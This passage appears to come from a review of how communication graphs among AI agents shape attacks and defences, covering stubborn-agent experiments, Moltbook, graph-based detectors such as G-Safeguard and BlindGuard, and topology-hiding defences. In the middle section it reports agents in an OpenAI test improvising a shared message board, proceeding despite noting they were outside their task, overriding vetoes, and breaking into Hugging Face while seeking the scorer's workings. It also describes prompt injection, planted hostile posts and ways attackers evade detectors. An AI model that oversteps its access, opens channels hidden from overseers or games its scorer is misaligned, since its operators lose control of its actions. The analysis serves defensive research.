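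However, the tests do not support a claim as broad as the title. Under ordinary averaging, connectivity determines how fast agents agree and has little influence on the average they reach, so finding no effect on the final average does not show whether connectivity affected speed. Dhayalkar also varied the number of stubborn agents but not their position, and position had the largest effect in Passaro and colleagues' simulations.

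Stubborn agents made up at most 10% of Dhayalkar's populations. They moved the average belief by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 100% to 0%. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population without capturing it. But 10% may have been too few to capture it, since the median critical fraction for random positions in the strong-hub network was 16%. The tasks also differ, because Dhayalkar's agents had opinions about facts and no reward for matching anyone.

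### Why ten thousand agents differ from six

Full connection means something different in the naming game's population of 10,000 than in the complete graph used in debates. In the naming game, an agent hears one word from one partner at a time, and full connection only means that the partner could be anyone. In a debate, each agent reads everyone's answers in each round, so if 10,000 agents debated like the group of six, each would have to read 9,999 answers per round.

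A single planted agent also makes up a much larger share of a small group. One agent in six is 17%, the same share as about 1,700 in 10,000.

Chance matters more in small groups as well. Suppose a fifth of an agent's possible partners are committed, as they are for an honest agent in a group of six with one planted. The probability that at least three of its last five meetings were with committed agents is

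10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 committed agents, about 460 of the 8,000 honest agents would be in this state at any moment, and that number would barely fluctuate. Among five honest agents, usually none and occasionally one or two would be in this state, which can be enough to make one run turn out differently from the next.

Flint and colleagues found that outcomes become practically certain above some population size. According to NERDS (2026), a research group that took part in the study, this size ranged from two agents for some combinations of model and words to around ten thousand for others. Adding agents can also change the outcome, for example by making a group settle on a word that its members individually disfavour. Results from six agents therefore can't simply be scaled up. Baronchelli similarly warns against placing a world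 of ten agents and a population of over a thousand on one curve.

### What a two-word game leaves out

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, and neither word is correct, so copying the majority makes sense, though it may be a mistake in a debate about a fact. The critical fractions are most relevant to matters that agents settle by convention, such as which prices trading agents treat as normal or how much testing coding agents consider sufficient.

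The committed agents are also unusually simple attackers. They never argue or send false information, so a filter for suspicious messages would find nothing. But the honest agents are unusually easy to fool. They remember words but not who said them, so they can't notice that one partner has given the same answer in every meeting. A real agent with a log of each partner's answers could learn to ignore that partner. We can also learn little from the game about injected commands, which don't have to win over a majority.

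Finally, a test with only two words leaves out an option that attackers may have in practice. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping*, a second paper by Flint and others (2026), for the point that a larger set of conventions opens indirect routes between them, which changes how difficult an attack is. In a hypothetical case, replacing convention A with C directly might take 40% of the population, while moving from A to B and then from B to C might take 10% for each step. An attacker who could reassign the same agents after the first step would then need only a quarter as many, and a test that included only A and C would make the population look much safer than it is.

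## What deployed agent networks have shown

Passaro and colleagues generated their networks, so they knew every link, but people who run real agents may know only which ones are supposed to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

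### A store that joined isolated agents

The most detailed account of who talked to whom is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs.

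OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. Each agent ran in its own closed environment, so the intended communication graph had no channels. But the agents all installed software from one shared package store, where they could leave text for others to read. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the resulting message board held over 70,000 messages and files.

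A graph of who can send messages to whom has to include such places. Let *W*(*u*) be the set of places where agent *u* can write, and *R*(*v*) the set of places that agent *v* can read. Then *u* has a channel to *v* whenever

*W*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one place belongs to both sets. If 1,200 agents can all read and write in one store, they form a complete graph with

1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800

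channels, none of which anybody designed. One more agent would add another 2,400. By the same rule, the ledger in Magentic-One and the shared documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* create channels too.

One could also draw the store as the hub of a star, since every message passes through it. Unlike most hubs, it contains no language model, and it neither checks nor paraphrases messages. A detail that might disappear along a chain of summarising agents therefore arrives intact.

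Far more agents could have used the board than did. OpenAI's technical report links participation to the difficulty of the task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. The agents that did not use the board are a poor comparison group because many of them had easier tasks or smaller reasoning budgets.

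### Coordinators on an open board

The board gave no agent a special position, but some agents became hubs. One of them took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

As the board filled up, the agents also stopped reading all of it. The list of messages grew so long that some agents set up personal mailboxes, an idea two of them seem to have had independently. About 25,000 messages were addressed to particular agents. Anyone could still read everything, but the network of who read whose messages had become much sparser than a complete graph.

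Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish. All eleven agents that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then, and activity fell sharply. This is the closest the incident comes to a test of removing hubs, but it can't show how much the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary participants disappeared with them and the attack had produced little that the agents wanted.

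The attack itself spread through the board very quickly. On 11 July, one agent posted a first success against Hugging Face. Participation then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Unlike the self-copying messages in laboratory tests, these posts did not need to tell readers to pass them on. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants. Only 25 mentioned a direct assignment, while 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work. (METR did not check these classifications in detail.)

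The agents wanted this information because they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed such a check. The agents got this expectation from the published paper on ExploitGym and did not correct it in over 70,000 messages and files. They did correct other mistakes on the board. When one agent wrongly predicted the next wave of computer restarts, others soon reported the error. They could observe restarts, but the scorer ran only after an agent had finished. This fits the experiments in which agents recovered from errors they could check and repeated those they could not. It also shows that redundancy helps little when all the senders rely on the same source, especially as about 95% of the agents ran the same model.

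Refusals by the extra readers did not provide much protection either. METR found that agents often noted they were acting outside their task but very rarely stopped because of it. An agent that refused could stay out of the attack but had no power to stop the others. The agents developed rules for vetoes, mostly to avoid interfering with one another's work, but these sometimes failed. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

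The board also did not verify who had written a message. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Lamport and colleagues assumed in their results for signed messages that every honest participant checks signatures.

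### The declared graph and the working graph

OpenAI says its models learn to use an official collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few sub-agents and exchange messages with them. That tool defines the declared graph, the one its designers intended. The working graph consists of the channels that agents actually use, and in July it included a board outside the tool. OpenAI thinks that training with the tool made agents more likely to improvise channels when the tool was switched off.

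The communication graph the agents were actually using had been visible for weeks. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating through the new store by the following afternoon.

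After the messages were deleted, the agents could still communicate because they shared a place where they could read and write. The board may also have returned so quickly because the research model behind most of the activity had been trained while an earlier board existed. A different model with the same access might not have used the store this way.

The graph's effect is hard to separate from other causes, because the agents also had impossible tasks, long running times and none of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its products' instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Those tests changed the agents' working conditions but not who could talk to whom. METR judges from the records that the group reached some goals that even long-running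 agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but it did not measure the difference between connected and isolated agents.

The map of the board leaves out some of the agents' communication. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the store, but agents also exchanged files on outside services. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran the same model. OpenAI set the period for the investigation, agreed the questions with METR and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosure.

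Such a case also becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta reported attacks by their own models on real systems in the following weeks. METR also mentions improvised message boards among other companies' agents. We can't estimate from these reports how often a shared store leads to harm, since companies have little reason to publish cases where agents left each other notes and nothing happened.

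### Hubs and hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote. Any agent can read any post, so the declared graph is close to complete, but actual communication between them is extremely uneven.

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) drew a link from each agent to every agent whose post or comment it had answered. By 4 February there were 209,504 such links among 22,021 agents, or 0.04% of those possible. The median agent had 5 links, counting both directions, while one agent had 16,879, or 8% of all links. Agents were on average only 2.39 steps apart. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that highly connected agents mostly interact with poorly connected ones, as in a star.

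The hub of a star is chosen by its designer, but an account on Moltbook can make itself a hub by writing a lot. In Li and colleagues' data, how often an account lay on the shortest path between two others correlated strongly with the number of agents it wrote to (0.88) and less strongly with the number that wrote to it (0.41). *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) separated accounts that comment widely from those that attract comments, and found that the two top-20 lists had no account in common. One account wrote 2,480 comments without posting. An attacker could copy that behaviour without first becoming popular, though a comment has an effect only if another agent reads it.

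These positions may not last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no accounts that remained dominant from day to day. Passaro and colleagues found that a convention is easiest to overturn from hubs, but they assumed a fixed network, so their finding may not carry over directly.

Most interaction on Moltbook goes one way. Price and colleagues found that 1% of links were returned, compared with 12.9% in the other network. At least part of the difference arises because Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post. By either measure, agents seldom have the repeated exchanges needed to correct a mistake through debate.

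Votes are a less reliable guide to influence. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes, but one post had 886,840 upvotes in a dataset with only 15,083 active accounts. Some of the extra votes could have come from silent accounts, which can also vote, as the site reported over 1.5 million sign-ups. However, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a post that explained a flaw in the voting system, so some of the votes may not have come from separate agents.

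This matters for the study's finding that posts containing attacks scored six times as high as others, averaging 309 points against 51. Four posts that urged agents to free themselves from human control, or made similar appeals, had nearly 2.8 million points between them. The study's detector flagged 15,915 posts and comments. Even if all of these were posts, those four would account for 56% of the points that attack posts received. Attack posts averaged 8.0 comments against 3.8 for others, which suggests a smaller advantage.

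Hostile text was certainly common. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and judged 18.3% toxic, manipulative or malicious. The category of manipulation was broad and probably caught some harmless posts. The 1.48% judged malicious is a firmer figure, because a security expert reviewed those posts. They included attempts to steal passwords and instructions to run commands on the reader's computer, often in ordinary technical discussions. An agent that read 100 posts at random would have a

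1 − 0.9852¹⁰⁰ ≈ 77%

chance of meeting at least one.

An agent can read a hostile instruction without obeying it. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the responses to attacks as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, but a compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent acted on the instruction. An agent that carried out a command without replying would not appear in these data. The network studies have the same limitation, since they record which agents answered a post but not which agents read it.

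Leaks are easier to document because the leaked information is in the post itself. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found access keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts. Distance limited leaks in *Topology Matters*, but it gives no protection on a public board because every reader is one step away. Brach and colleagues nevertheless consider the platform closer to a harmless flood of low-quality text than to a catastrophe.

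There are also fewer independent senders than accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that one message promoting a cryptocurrency token was posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and that 13.7% of all agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or matching schedules. People can also post through agent accounts. An agent that trusted a claim because many accounts repeated it could be relying on a single operator.

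## Trials of defences that watch or change the graph

The operator of a private system can cut an agent's channels in the middle of a task, whereas a reader on Moltbook can't stop a hostile account from reaching other readers. Several research groups have built software that watches the messages between agents and cuts off the agents it suspects. When detection works well, the differences between graphs nearly disappear, because a lie that reaches no other agent does about the same damage in any graph, but the harm from a false alarm still depends heavily on the graph.

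### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a defence that runs after every round of discussion.

1. It builds a graph of the conversation. Each agent gets a list of numbers that represents what it has written so far, and each channel gets one that represents the messages on it.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, repeatedly updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send to it. It then converts the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
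3. G-Safeguard removes the outgoing channels of every agent with a high probability. If *S* is the set of suspects, the channels in the next round are

*E*(*t* + 1) = *E*(*t*) \ {(*u*, *v*) : *u* ∈ *S*}.

The suspects can still read messages, but nobody hears them.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents in which they had labelled the attackers. They then tested it with that model and four others: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Some attackers argued for wrong answers, some passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and some argued from false text planted in their memory. The table gives the percentage of agents that were wrong or followed the attacker after three rounds, without and with the defence, averaged over the five models. (The attackers themselves can't be included, since some individual rates are close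 to zero.)

| Graph | Commonsense questions | Exam questions | Mathematics | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 47.6 → 29.3 | 37.5 → 16.2 | 11.0 → 8.0 | 37.2 → 29.8 | 31.2 → 18.4 |
| Tree | 48.4 → 30.8 | 32.8 → 16.0 | 10.5 → 7.2 | 40.8 → 28.9 | 31.4 → 15.2 |
| Star | 55.3 → 29.4 | 36.5 → 15.1 | 9.7 → 6.9 | 40.4 → 20.7 | 35.5 → 17.8 |
| Random graph | 53.9 → 29.4 | 42.9 → 14.5 | 10.3 → 7.1 | 32.4 → 22.3 | 29.7 → 16.4 |

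With the defence, the gap between the best and worst graphs shrank from 7.7 points to 1.5 on the commonsense questions and from 10.1 to 1.6 on the exam questions. Before the agents exchanged any messages, 25% to 28% of them got the commonsense questions wrong. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the models themselves, not the graph.

Against tool attacks, the gap between graphs stayed at 8 to 9 points. With GPT-4o-mini, the model the detector had learned from, the rate fell from 26–48% to about 3–4%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with the defence than without it in all four graphs (25.0% against 16.7% in the star, for example), a failure hidden by an average over five models.

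The detector, trained on groups of eight agents, also worked in groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. Even its weakest result in the larger groups, with 65 agents, was a fall from 50.8% to 11.5%.

Wang and colleagues report how often the detector classified agents correctly, usually more than 75% of the time under memory attacks, but they don't give a separate false-alarm rate. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flags anyone would classify 62.5% of agents correctly if three of eight were attackers. The attackers also followed fixed instructions and didn't try to avoid detection. The training data included graphs of every density up to the complete graph, but the results for individual graphs omit the complete graph and the ring.

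### BlindGuard: learning from normal conversations

Operators seldom have labelled examples of the next attack, so *BlindGuard* (August 2025) trains its detector only on conversations without attackers. A language model turns each agent's answer into a vector, *x*. For each agent, a small neural network then compresses *x*, a weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors, and the average vector for the whole group into a single vector, *z*.

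The researchers made artificial attackers by pushing the vectors of some honest agents in random directions:

*x̃* = *x* + α‖*x*‖ · ε/‖ε‖,

where ε is a random vector and α, set to 0.8, controls the size of the push. The network learns to give normal agents similar vectors and the altered ones different vectors. In use, the suspicion score of agent *i* is

*s*(*i*) = −(1/*N*) Σ sim(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*), summed over all *N* agents *j*,

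where sim measures how closely two vectors point the same way. An agent is suspicious if it differs from the group. BlindGuard then cuts off the three agents with the highest scores.

BlindGuard always cuts off three agents because every test had exactly three attackers, so for each attacker it missed, it cut off an honest agent. The published rates are consistent with groups of eight agents and about 60 questions per condition. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini for attackers who argued for wrong answers to commonsense questions. The last column shows how often BlindGuard scored a randomly chosen attacker higher than a randomly chosen honest agent; guessing would give 50%.

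| Graph | Attack success, no defence (%) | With G-Safeguard (%) | With BlindGuard (%) | Attacker scored higher by BlindGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 80.0 |
| Tree | 33.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 74.7 |
| Star | 50.3 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 85.8 |
| Random graph | 42.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 75.1 |

The star had the highest rate without a defence and the lowest with BlindGuard, though its rate with BlindGuard was too close to those of the chain and the tree to call it safer. The gap between the best and worst graphs fell from 17 points to 8. BlindGuard also lowered the rate for tool attacks from 40–48% to 13–18%, and for attacks through poisoned reference text in memory from 18–26% to 7–10%. With Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, it lowered the commonsense rate from 75% to 46% in the random graph and from 68% to 37% in the tree, so the gap between graphs didn't shrink.

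G-Safeguard did better in the table because it had trained on the same kind of attack. When the researchers trained it on false arguments and tested it on poisoned memory, it scored the attacker higher only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard.

BlindGuard also benefited from knowing the number of attackers. In a more realistic version without this knowledge, it cut off every agent that scored above a fixed threshold. The attack rate in the star rose from 22.0% to 27.0% for false arguments and from 9.3% to 15.7% for poisoned memory, while the rates in the chain and the tree hardly changed.

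Neither defence seemed to harm normal work. Without attackers, accuracy on the two sets of questions was 90% and 100% in every graph, and each defence changed it by at most one question in 60. BlindGuard added about 6% to the running time. But each agent in this test could answer the questions alone, so silencing a few honest ones would barely reduce accuracy. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how the defences would affect a customer-service office in which one agent holds the order records.

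The researchers also tried two attackers that adapted to BlindGuard. One knew the correct answer and copied the style of its reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. This had little effect on detection, and the attack succeeded 21% to 28% of the time. In the other test, one attacker wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its partners. That attack succeeded 17% to 19% of the time in the chain, star and random graphs, the only three with a legible result for BlindGuard. Both are mild forms of adaptation, because neither attacker could query the detector and revise its message until the score fell.

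A case in the appendix suggests how a better attacker might evade detection. The agents had to calculate the chance that a pupil would have to hand in homework. Attackers who stayed on the subject and added plausible caveats went undetected, while honest agents who laid out the calculation in an unusual format looked suspicious. A detector that looks for agents unlike the rest will tend to flag an honest dissenter, who may be the only agent that is right if most of the group already believes the lie.

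### What it costs to cut a hub

*BlindGuard* describes two ways detection can go wrong in a star. If the detector misses an outer attacker, that attacker can mislead the honest hub, which then passes the false answer to everyone. Flagging an honest agent by mistake can be harmless or even useful. In one run, the agents had to decide where an aristocratic fox hunter might live, and the detector wrongly flagged the honest hub. An outer attacker's false answer had already reached the hub, but the false alarm stopped the attack because the hub could no longer pass the answer on and the outer agents had no other channels.

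This may explain an odd result in another of their tests. A simpler detector without the trained network was much worse at finding attackers in the star (66% against 86%), but the attack success rate was almost the same (21.3% against 22.0%). Some of the simpler detector's mistakes may have silenced the hub and so contained the attack.

The drawback is that the outer agents can no longer communicate. In a six-agent graph with two-way channels, cutting a suspect's outgoing channels leaves five other agents, which form ten pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs can still exchange messages, directly or through others.

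| Agent cut off | Channels removed | Pairs still connected, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in a complete graph | 5 | 10 |
| Any agent in a ring | 2 | 10 |
| Outer agent in a star | 1 | 10 |
| Hub of a star | 5 | 0 |
| End of a chain | 1 | 10 |
| Second place in a chain | 2 | 6 |
| Third place in a chain | 2 | 4 |

In a six-agent system, cutting off the hub of a star removes five channels and ends all communication among the other agents. Cutting off one agent in a complete graph also removes five channels but leaves the others fully connected. If a false alarm cuts off a random agent, an average of 1.7 of the ten pairs of remaining agents lose contact in the star, compared with 3.3 in the chain. The chain does worse because four of its six agents are the only link between others, whereas the star has only one such agent.

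Whether the loss matters depends on the task. In *NetSafe*'s factual test, the honest agents in the star were far more accurate before any discussion than after ten rounds with a liar at the hub, so cutting off the hub after the first round would have preserved their better answers. But in Magentic-One, the specialists wait for instructions from the Orchestrator, so cutting it off stops the task.

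Repeated checks make this worse. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest hub 2% of the time and checks it after each of ten rounds. If these errors are independent, it will cut off the hub in

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of clean runs. An operator could demand stronger evidence before cutting a hub, but a corrupted hub is also the attacker's most effective position, so hesitation is expensive too. A standby hub that has not read the suspect messages would ease the dilemma. Another option is to correct messages without cutting anyone off, as the Inspector did in the earlier coding experiment.

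It also helps to know whether the hub is an attacker or a victim, because an operator could clear an infected hub's memory and keep it in service. *INFA-Guard* (2026) trains a detector to separate original attackers from honest agents that they have infected. An infected agent must have received the falsehood from a neighbour, so if the detector labels an agent as infected but finds nothing wrong with its neighbours, the defence either removes that label or changes a neighbour's. The choice depends on how high the infection score is and whether it is rising.

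### Cutting channels instead of agents

A defence can also leave a suspected agent in place and remove only its dangerous connections. If the hub of a star has picked up a command to delete a file, cutting its channel to the file manager removes one of ten channels and keeps the other outer agents in contact. The MESA ranking of Li and colleagues could help defenders choose which channels to watch.

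*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea while the task is running. Its graph neural network tracks how the interactions change over time and calculates node risk entropy for agents and edge attack conductivity for channels. Entropy generally measures unpredictability, so node risk entropy is presumably highest for agents whose condition is hardest to predict. Edge attack conductivity, going by its name, estimates how easily an attack would pass along a channel. TopoSHIELD then removes high-risk channels and isolates whole groups of agents that it classifies as compromised.

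With GPT-4o, this lowered toxicity by 58% while the agents still succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks. Toxicity measures offensive or harmful language, so the result may not apply to a polite lie or a short command. A single overall reduction also doesn't show whether the graphs became more alike. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also models the conversation as a graph that changes over time, to catch invented facts and injected errors before they spread.

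A preliminary experiment in *MAS-Shield* (2025) tested a single-point defence on graphs including the ring and the complete graph, which are missing from the per-graph results in *G-Safeguard* and *BlindGuard*. The last column shows how much of the loss from the attack the defence recovered.

| Graph | Score, no attack | Under attack | With the defence | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
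| Star | 91.8 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 69 |
| Complete graph | 90.9 | 68.8 | 82.4 | 61 |
| Chain | 91.5 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 59 |
| Tree | 90.7 | 65.3 | 79.8 | 57 |
| Ring | 88.9 | 65.4 | 78.3 | 55 |

This defence raised every score but widened the gap between graphs from 3.5 to 6.3 points. The star's lead would make sense if the defended point was the hub, which every message passes through. In a ring, a check at one agent misses messages that travel the other way round. The differences are small, though, and the ring also had the lowest score before the attack.

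### Limits on what may cross between groups

These defences must recognise an attack before they act. A designer can instead divide the agents into groups in advance and restrict what passes between them. Jing and colleagues review such designs and suggest that separate memories and privileges, along with monitoring of the graph, may last longer than general filters for hostile prompts. One of their examples, AgentSafe, arranges data in levels to reduce unsafe sharing between agents. They also discuss typed interfaces, which accept only certain kinds of content.

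Suppose the refund shop's customer-facing agent can send the others only an order number, a date and a reason chosen from a list. An instruction hidden in a customer's email, such as one to send out the customer list, then can't reach the other agents because none of the three fields can hold it. A false date still fits in the date field, so a narrow interface protects well against injected commands but hardly at all against false facts. Extra honest neighbours do roughly the opposite. A narrow interface also blocks useful messages the designer did not foresee, such as a warning that the customer seems to be impersonating someone.

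The argument for isolation rests mostly on individual designs, which Jing and colleagues do not compare on the same task and graph. The earlier trials of RECONS, which checks recipients, and Liang and colleagues' T-Guard, which restricts contaminated agents, also support such limits. However, T-Guard's restrictions may contribute little to its success.

Boundaries between agents also fail if they can be changed. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* warns about systems in which an agent designs the graph for each task. An attacker who manipulates that agent could have it connect a public chatbot to a sensitive database, and a check of the original design would not reveal the new connection. A defence that only removes channels can't create such a route, but agents can create one through shared storage, as they did in OpenAI's test when they used a package store to exchange messages.

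### Hiding the graph

An attacker who obtains the agents' messages can often work out which agents messaged which, because an agent's output tends to resemble what it has just read. Two defences from late 2026 try to disguise the graph.

The first defence is MIRAGE, which He, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*. The agents work on the real graph, while outsiders see a rewritten record that fits a false one. MIRAGE picks a false graph with the same agents but sufficiently different channels, then adds text that suggests those channels and rewords passages that would reveal the real ones.

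He and colleagues tested systems averaging about five to seven agents on 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. In systems whose graphs came from one automatic design tool, an existing method for inferring the graph ranked a real channel above a non-existent one 64% to 68% of the time under MIRAGE, compared with 70% to 81% under simpler defences, such as instructing the agents to ignore suspicious requests. Guessing would give 50%, so MIRAGE hides the graph only partly. The agents' accuracy fell slightly, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

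Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, object that MIRAGE fails if the attacker gets the original messages, for example from an agent's memory. Their defence adds false channels inside the system and sends plausible messages along them, chosen so that they barely change the receivers' answers. They tested it in chains, trees and stars, with agents running Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 3.5 9B.

Cheung and colleagues score the attacker's reconstruction from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and invented channels. The best attack scored over 0.87 without the defence and 0.62 with it. When the attacker first tried to filter out the false messages, the score fell to about 0.5 because the filters also removed many real ones. Adding three false channels used about 1,000 extra tokens.

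Task accuracy stayed within the preset 5-point margin in 16 of 18 combinations of model, graph and benchmark. In the other two, both stars answering difficult science questions, accuracy fell by about two points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than five. With Llama in the chain, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on exam questions and 4.4 points on mathematics. A plausible reason is that the false messages gave later agents a second source of information. The false messages might also carry hostile text, since the sender writes each one using its own output.

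Neither trial measured whether disguising the graph makes a later attack less likely to succeed. The best evidence that it might is that Liang and colleagues' attack succeeded far more often when it used the inferred graph than when it flooded the system without regard to the graph. Disguise would do little against an agent already planted at the hub, which can reach every other agent without knowing the graph. It also protects less when the design is public. Illusion obscured MetaGPT's graph while barely changing the system's success rate at writing code (73.4% before and 73.3% after), but anyone can look up the order in which MetaGPT's agents work.
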